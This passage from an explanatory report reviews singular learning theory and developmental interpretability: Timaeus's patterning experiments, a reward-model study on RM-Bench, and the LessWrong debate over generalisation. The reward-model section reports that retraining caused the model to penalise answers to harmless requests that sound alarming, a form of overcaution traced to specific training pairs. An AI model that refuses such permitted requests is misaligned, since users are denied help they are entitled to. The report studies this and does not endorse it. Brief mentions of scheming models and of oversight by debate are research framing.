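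The failure at 0 is unsurprising, since a model is unlikely to learn to predict repeated phrases when training doesn't reward it. A simple rule for finding repeated phrases might have worked as well, but the researchers' contribution was to get the weights from measured responses instead of a definition of induction. Suppressing induction also changed the model's responses to numbers, word endings and opening brackets, so the intervention was not perfectly targeted.

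#### Choosing between two algorithms

The second, harder test trained small transformers to decide whether a string of brackets was correctly nested. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order, so a network could get every training example right either by checking the nesting or just by counting brackets. Testing it on the excluded strings shows which rule it learned, because only a network that checks nesting rejects them.

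Wang and Murfet measured how each training example affected the LLC of each solution. Since Bayesian learning favours the simpler of two equally accurate solutions, making one more complex should make models more likely to learn the other. They identified two kinds of string with contrasting effects, generated more of each, and trained 100 new models on each version of the data.

| Training data | Intended effect | Measured effect on the LLC | Mean accuracy on excluded strings |
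|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | None | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | Make nesting more complex | Rose for nesting, hardly changed for counting | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | Make counting more complex | Fell for both, most of all for nesting | 0.497 |

With the "almost nested" strings, all 100 models learned to count, as predicted. With the "almost equal" strings, more models learned to check nesting, but this was because the strings made nesting simpler, whereas the researchers had meant to make counting more complex. They suggested that the changes may have been too large for the linear approximation.

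The researchers added only strings on which both rules give the same answer, so they influenced how the models would treat unfamiliar strings without showing them any such strings. But this control was far from complete, since mean accuracy on the excluded strings was 0.497 and many models still failed on them.

### Billion-parameter models

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) reports, in a summary of the field, that researchers have applied the LLC and related methods to Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a 9-billion-parameter reward model. Both figures are right, but they come from very different experiments.

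The 6.9-billion figure comes from *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025), which measured the LLC of whole models without using susceptibilities or patterning. The researchers rounded each model's parameters to fewer and fewer possible values until the loss had risen by 0.5. In theory, a model with a higher LLC needs finer rounding because smaller errors in its parameters raise the loss. Over a large part of training, the number of values required did rise linearly with the estimated LLC (R² = 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit).

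Urdshals and colleagues regard this as an independent check on LLC estimates in large models. The check is useful, but both quantities increase during training, so they would tend to correlate even if they were unrelated. The fits also leave out some checkpoints. The team still counted sensitivity to sampling settings among the main limitations.

The 9-billion figure does involve patterning. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) worked on a reward model, which scores possible answers so that developers can train a chatbot to produce ones that people prefer. Reward models tend to favour long and heavily formatted answers. The benchmark RM-Bench tests for this by varying the style of correct and incorrect answers. The correct answer has the more elaborate style on the Easy split, the styles match on Normal, and the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style on Hard.

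The researchers estimated how each of 74,508 training examples affected the losses on the three splits. They then calculated weights for the examples, meant to raise the loss on Easy and lower it on Hard, and retrained the model. A second version targeted 15 losses, one for each combination of split and subject area. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five training runs. RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark.

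| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 77.4 |
| Three-loss target | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 76.0 |
| Fifteen-loss target | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 73.1 |

The three-loss version raised accuracy on Hard by 14.2 points, from below chance to somewhat above it, and narrowed the gap between Easy and Hard from 45 points to 17. But accuracy on Normal, where style gives no clue, fell slightly, so the model had become less biased but no better at judging content.

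As a side effect, accuracy on Easy fell by 44 points for harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. The researchers traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which people had preferred a long answer to a short refusal. The new weights for these pairs were close to zero. Restoring them to normal cut the drop to 13 points and kept the gain on Hard. This is perhaps the most practical result in the paper, because the researchers connected an unwanted behaviour to specific training data and confirmed the connection by retraining.

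The weights also improved accuracy on Hard in other models, without any new measurements. In two models from the same family, Google's Gemma 2, the gain was 16.0 points at 2 billion parameters and 13.6 points at 27 billion. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, it was only 2.8 points.

The result looks more modest next to competing methods. SteerRM, which suppresses formatting features found by sparse autoencoders, gained up to 13.2 points on a different model without retraining. Patterning took about 2,000 GPU-hours for the measurements alone, plus a full training run for each target. The problem also largely disappears with much more data. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 40 million preference pairs scores 93.5% on Hard.

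The reward-model experiment also departed from the original idea of patterning by targeting benchmark losses, which measure behaviour. Wang and Murfet had targeted a circuit and the complexity of two algorithms. Elliott and Murfet note that when the measured quantities are losses on individual examples, the result is a Bayesian version of influence functions, an established way to estimate how training examples affect predictions. No published experiment has yet used patterning to build a chosen internal mechanism in a model of this size.

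Ji and colleagues' own experiment raises doubts about such measurements in large models. They intervened directly on components of Pythia-1B to identify those it uses to match brackets, then compared those components' importance with the geometry of the loss at 154 checkpoints. Changes in ordinary curvature correlated with changes in importance (median correlation 0.51), but largely because both followed a trend shared by the whole model. A count of constrained directions, which is closer to the LLC, was more specific to each component.

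They also found that SGLD with standard settings moved each weight by several times its own size, which changed the model's predictions. When they made the pull towards the trained model strong enough to prevent this, the samples reflected only the pull, not the loss. This criticism affects the LLC estimates more than the reward-model result, which was tested by whether retraining worked, not by whether the sampler was accurate.

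### The limits of a linear approximation

A susceptibility is a derivative, so its predictions are exact only for infinitely small changes in the data. In the two-structure example, suppose that b units of the second kind of data actually raise the second structure by b − 0.4b². A change of 0.1 then produces 96% of the predicted effect, but a change of 1 produces only 60%. With a stronger curve, a large enough change could lower the structure instead of raising it.

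The reward-model experiment called for shifts about as large as the losses themselves, far outside the range where the approximation is reliable. In the three-loss version, 5.3% of the training examples received negative weights, and in the fifteen-loss version 18.1% did. The researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers in these examples, which they describe as a heuristic.

Wang, Donoway and Murfet say that the theory supplies only the direction of the change, and that they have to find a suitable size by experiment. They call the usefulness of that direction for large changes "an empirical finding of this paper, not a consequence of the theory". This is reasonable, and the consistent gains across five training runs and three sizes of Gemma support it. But they chose both the target and its strength by comparing several options on RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, so some of the success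 comes from the search, and neither benchmark is a fully independent test.

Even a perfectly linear response would leave a gap between the measurement and its use, because the researchers measure responses around a finished model but apply the new weights from the start of another training run. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) makes the related point that susceptibilities describe a local posterior, not what a network does when training continues, and that the framework does not address whether the response is reproducible. Wang and Murfet acknowledge that they assume ordinary training finds the solutions that Bayesian learning favours. Their repeated training runs are some evidence that this assumption holds well enough in their two tasks.

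The researchers plan to develop an online form of patterning, in which they would adjust the data repeatedly during training. Measuring again after each small change would keep every step closer to the range where a linear approximation works. But each measurement of a 9-billion-parameter model takes 2,000 GPU-hours, so repeating it would require a lot of compute.

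## How did LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and other researchers respond?

Three months before Timaeus launched, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues proposed in *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (July 2023) to explain trained networks by finding the phase transitions in their training and working out which structures formed in each. They focused on transitions because other researchers had already found several, sudden changes are easy to detect, and the resulting structures might be alike across networks, as organs are across mice. At a minimum, researchers would learn from the method when and where to look inside a network. Ideally, developers could use it to prevent misaligned values or dangerous capabilities from forming, or to abort a training run.

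The founders also listed four ways the agenda could fail. Too few important structures might form in transitions, or transitions might be so common that nobody could identify the important ones. Each transition might involve most of the network, or the structures might be too isolated to explain the whole model. The founders planned six months of checks on known examples and expected to know afterward whether the approach "has legs".

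John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, commented that the post undersold the case for phase transitions. He argued that a model changes gradually between transitions, so observers can see where it is heading, but their extrapolations fail at a transition. In his view, this makes transitions the most important moments to detect.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of alignment, later assessed the post for LessWrong's annual review of older posts. Kosoy called it "one of the most interesting extant AI alignment research agendas", because it tackled deep learning directly with suitable mathematics and balanced theory with experiment. The review also raised three reservations:

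- Kosoy was not convinced that phase transitions should be the central object of study. SLT might explain generalisation, meaning success on examples outside the training data, with or without them. A theory of generalisation could show when alignment methods will keep working in new situations, and might even help to infer human values from behaviour, since people also learn.
- SLT describes ideal Bayesian inference, which is too expensive to compute, and not the gradient descent that engineers use. Kosoy suggested extending the theory to a practical algorithm, perhaps a sampler that approaches Bayesian inference in the limit.
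- The theory covers a huge class of models and does not identify what is special about neural networks.

Kosoy thought SLT would become "the theory for understanding deep learning" if the last two gaps were filled. Nobody had replied to the review by September 2025. The later research narrows these gaps only a little. Timaeus came to rely on samplers of the general kind Kosoy mentioned, but used them to measure networks rather than to model their training. Hitchcock and Hoogland found that existing convergence proofs do not cover these samplers.

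The founders had themselves admitted that their use of "phase transition" was loose, because a training run resembles a single particle and physics has no phase transitions for single particles. They conjectured that most of the sudden changes people had reported in training were still transitions in SLT's sense, because the shape of the loss landscape governs both. This argument is weak, since the landscape governs gradual changes too. Within eight months, Timaeus had switched to the term "developmental stages".

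By September 2025 the agenda post had a score of 194 and ten comments on LessWrong. *Announcing Timaeus* had a score of 188 and *Timaeus's First Four Months* had 173. Posts from 2025 scored lower. In April 2025, Hoogland's author page showed 96 points and one comment for *Timaeus in 2024*, and 64 points and four comments for a hiring post from January. Scores measure readers' interest, not correctness, and the newer posts had had less time to collect votes. Still, forum readers seem to have been more interested in the original proposal than in progress on it.

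### Does SLT explain generalisation?

The most detailed objection from outside the group was Joar Skalse's *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), which challenged the idea that SLT explains why neural networks generalise. A network with 500,000 parameters, trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits, usually does well on new images, but a polynomial with as many coefficients, fitted to 50,000 points, would probably do badly on new points. Redundant parameters cannot fully explain the difference, because such networks can often fit randomly assigned labels too, so they are flexible enough to learn useless rules. They must therefore have some tendency to learn useful rules instead, which researchers call an inductive bias.

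Skalse argued in four steps:

1. To explain how a learner generalises, one must explain its inductive bias.
2. In a Bayesian learner, two things determine this bias: the prior probabilities of the parameter settings, and the parameter-function map, which gives the function that each setting produces.
3. SLT abstracts away from both.
4. SLT therefore cannot explain generalisation.

Skalse gave the example of a model that represents polynomials up to x⁴ with 15 parameters. One parameter sets the constant term, the product of two sets the coefficient of x, and so on up to a product of five for x⁴. Skalse claimed that SLT favours complicated solutions here, because their parameters can move in more directions without changing the function.

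Commenters doubted the example, and it does not work as stated. Under the volume law, each of the five coefficients adds 1/2 to λ, whether one parameter sets it or a product of several. λ is therefore 5/2 for every polynomial in the family, and the multiplicity breaks the tie in favour of the constant functions. The general point still holds, because in Lau and colleagues' one-parameter model a random lookup table has a lower λ than a trivial function.

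Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected to the third step. He argued that λ depends on the data, the prior and the map, and that in Bayesian learning the expected generalisation error is approximately λ/n for n examples. Both points are correct, but the explanation still needs an argument that neural networks give useful functions a low λ, because Watanabe's theorems hold for a very wide range of maps.

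Daniel Murfet largely accepted this in a reply under *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. Murfet thought SLT came close to explaining how a model with so many parameters can generalise at all, provided that results for unlimited data and Bayesian learning carry over to practice. But its results were "far from resolving" why neural networks in particular do so on real data. Murfet thought SLT did offer a way to restate this question as why networks have a low λ on natural data. Skalse agreed that this was useful, but thought it more promising to study the parameter-function map directly.

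One commenter sketched the kind of argument that could fill the gap. If a network with three neurons generates the data and a network with four learns it, the spare neuron creates extra ways to change the parameters without affecting the output. This lowers λ, which makes data from a smaller network easier for the larger one to learn. Skalse replied that this assumes the world resembles the output of small networks, which is close to assuming that their inductive bias is right.

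The discussion also covered how SLT's supporters had presented the theory. Murfet called the title of Hoogland's essay "Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick" "clickbaity", and had met people who believed that SLT had solved the problem. He conceded that, to the extent that such writing misled readers, it was "doing a disservice to the ongoing scientific work". Liam Carroll defended the title of another essay, "Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor", saying that almost nobody had heard of SLT and an introduction had to attract attention. By the end, the two sides agreed on most of the mathematics. Skalse and Carroll both expected λ to correlate with simplicity in real networks, but Skalse insisted that this was an extra assumption and not a consequence of the theory.

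### What later experiments add

Skalse also objected to SLT's reliance on unlimited data, since classical statistics already explains why learners generalise when data is plentiful. Murfet answered that only experiments could show how much data the free-energy formula needs, and that it had worked surprisingly well with little data in a toy model. According to *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, the errors in the approximation could grow exponentially with the number of parameters when data is finite, which is a reason for caution about larger models.

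Skalse was less worried than Murfet about the difference between Bayesian learning and gradient descent. The regression experiment by Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues suggests that Murfet and Kosoy were right to take this difference seriously, because some networks never switched to memorising, although the Bayesian formula predicts that they would.

Some evidence now supports the assumption that λ tracks simplicity. According to *We have pretty robust measurements of complexity of algorithms from SLT*, the LLC closely matched the known complexity of both memorising and generalising networks in an experiment on modular addition (addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock). In Timaeus's small language model, the attention heads with low refined LLCs also followed simpler rules.

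Wang and Murfet's bracket experiment comes closest to addressing Skalse's question. When they raised the measured LLC of the nesting rule, all 100 networks learned to count instead. This is good evidence that λ is related to inductive bias in that task, but it does not explain why networks trained on ordinary data so often learn rules that work beyond that data.

Murfet's March 2024 essay *Simple versus Short* also bears on the dispute. It examines many researchers' assumption that Bayesian learning favours programs with short descriptions. Murfet considered a computer that reads a program one symbol at a time and sometimes misreads a symbol. If a single misreading can spoil the output, the probability of a wrong answer is proportional to the misreading probability h, and the loss is proportional to h², so the symbol adds 1/2 to λ. If the program can recover from any single misreading, a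 wrong answer requires at least two. Its probability is then at most of order h² and the loss at most of order h⁴, so the symbol adds at most 1/4.

Two programs of the same length and accuracy can therefore have different values of λ, and Bayesian learning favors the one that corrects errors. This supports Skalse's view that a low λ is not the same as a short description. It also shows that λ can reflect how a program works, not just how many parameters it uses.

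Murfet wrote that nobody knew whether neural network training shares this preference, and suggested looking at "backup heads", attention heads that take over when another one fails. One reader reviewed the essay favourably and had used its idea to think about whether training would produce scheming models, but summarised it as showing that training "tends to select programs which are robust to errors in their inputs". The essay was about errors in reading the program, not errors in its inputs, and it established nothing about neural network training. Murfet had worried about this kind of misreading in the discussion with Skalse.

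### Could the research speed up AI capabilities?

In a comment on the agenda post, Mikhail Samin asked whether researchers could predict a transition, and whether doing so would help advance AI capabilities. Murfet replied that transitions seemed to show up in λ earlier than in training or test performance, but did not address the question about capabilities.

When it launched, Timaeus acknowledged that fundamental progress in its field carried a risk. It therefore chose to decide project by project what to publish, a policy that Resolution has since relaxed. The concern is reasonable, since a method for preventing an unwanted ability could also help a developer produce a useful one. Wang and Murfet have already made induction heads form earlier by changing the training data, although only in a 3-million-parameter model.

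### Outside the forums

The UK AISI included several of Timaeus's ideas in the research agenda for its £30 million Alignment Project. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* asked whether LLCs measured during training could predict sudden changes in a model's capabilities or honesty, and whether susceptibilities could show what change in the training data would produce a chosen change in behaviour. The institute knew of no earlier work on some of its questions, including how to build a "data distribution compiler", which would turn a description of a desired model into training data. Patterning is an early attempt at this.

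The institute was not an independent judge. It helped fund Timaeus, and Timaeus reported in early 2025 that the two were working on a project together. Members of the institute's alignment team later co-founded Resolution. The institute's agenda shows that a government body thought these questions worth pursuing, but it provides no evidence about the answers.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026), a review of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, gave a broader assessment. None of its authors lists an affiliation with Timaeus, though some have worked on related approaches. One of them, Naomi Saphra, had earlier proposed studying models through their training, and the founders of Timaeus had credited her proposal. Another, Stella Biderman, favours a related programme that aims to predict and control what models learn.

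Barez and colleagues treated developmental interpretability as one of six main orientations in the field. They said its central empirical result was that changes in the LLC match changes in a network's structure. But researchers had found these matches after training, and nobody had yet used the LLC to predict a transition before it happened. Timaeus had written in February 2025 that its papers verified "key predictions" of SLT, but these were not forecasts of upcoming transitions.

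This is a serious gap in the original case for the agenda, because developers can stop a dangerous training run only if they get a warning in time. Research outside Timaeus has the same gap. Barez and colleagues said that nearly all the evidence for early-warning signals inside models is retrospective.

The reviewers also described experiments in which many attention heads gradually learned to recognise repeated patterns and together produced a sudden jump in performance. These induction heads were one of the two main examples in the 2023 agenda, so the finding weakens the idea that a sharp transition in behaviour marks a sharp change inside the network. The reviewers said developmental interpretability aims mainly at explanation, not at prediction or intervention. That description fits the early experiments on training stages better than it fits patterning.

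The November 2026 paper on Pythia-1B is a more direct outside test. All three authors work at the University of California, Los Angeles, and they acknowledge no funding from Timaeus or Resolution. Ji and colleagues first identified, without geometric measurements, 26 of the model's 144 components that it uses to match brackets. At the end of training, LLC estimates ranked all 144 components in roughly the same order as the damage caused by removing them (correlation 0.64). On brackets in natural text, where the researchers had not identified which components the model uses, the correlation was only 0.16.

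Ji and colleagues' results also leave unclear what SLT adds to simpler measures, because most of the useful information in their test came from ordinary curvature, which researchers can measure without SLT. One argument for the LLC is that it detects directions in which the loss rises more slowly than a parabola, which the Hessian misses. But within the region where the model's predictions stayed nearly the same, the loss's departure from a parabola changed the estimate by about 0.03% at one typical setting. The measure that best followed a component's importance during training was also based on curvature. The researchers still concluded that SLT and circuit analysis describe the same object, and their mathematics supports a close connection. They tested only one model on one artificial task.

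### The founders' view in 2026

The founders of Resolution expected SLT to supply the "knobs" for training and hoped that scalable oversight would supply the settings. In debate, for example, which is a form of scalable oversight, two AI systems argue before a judge, and theorists try to prove that honesty is the best strategy. Such a proof is of little use if training never leads the systems to that strategy, and the founders thought learning theory could help show whether it does.

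This is narrower than the role they proposed in 2023, when they hoped detecting transitions might be enough to stop misaligned values from forming. The reward-model experiment shows why the settings matter. The new weights reduced the bias towards elaborate answers, but nothing in the target protected the model's judgement of harmless requests that sounded alarming.
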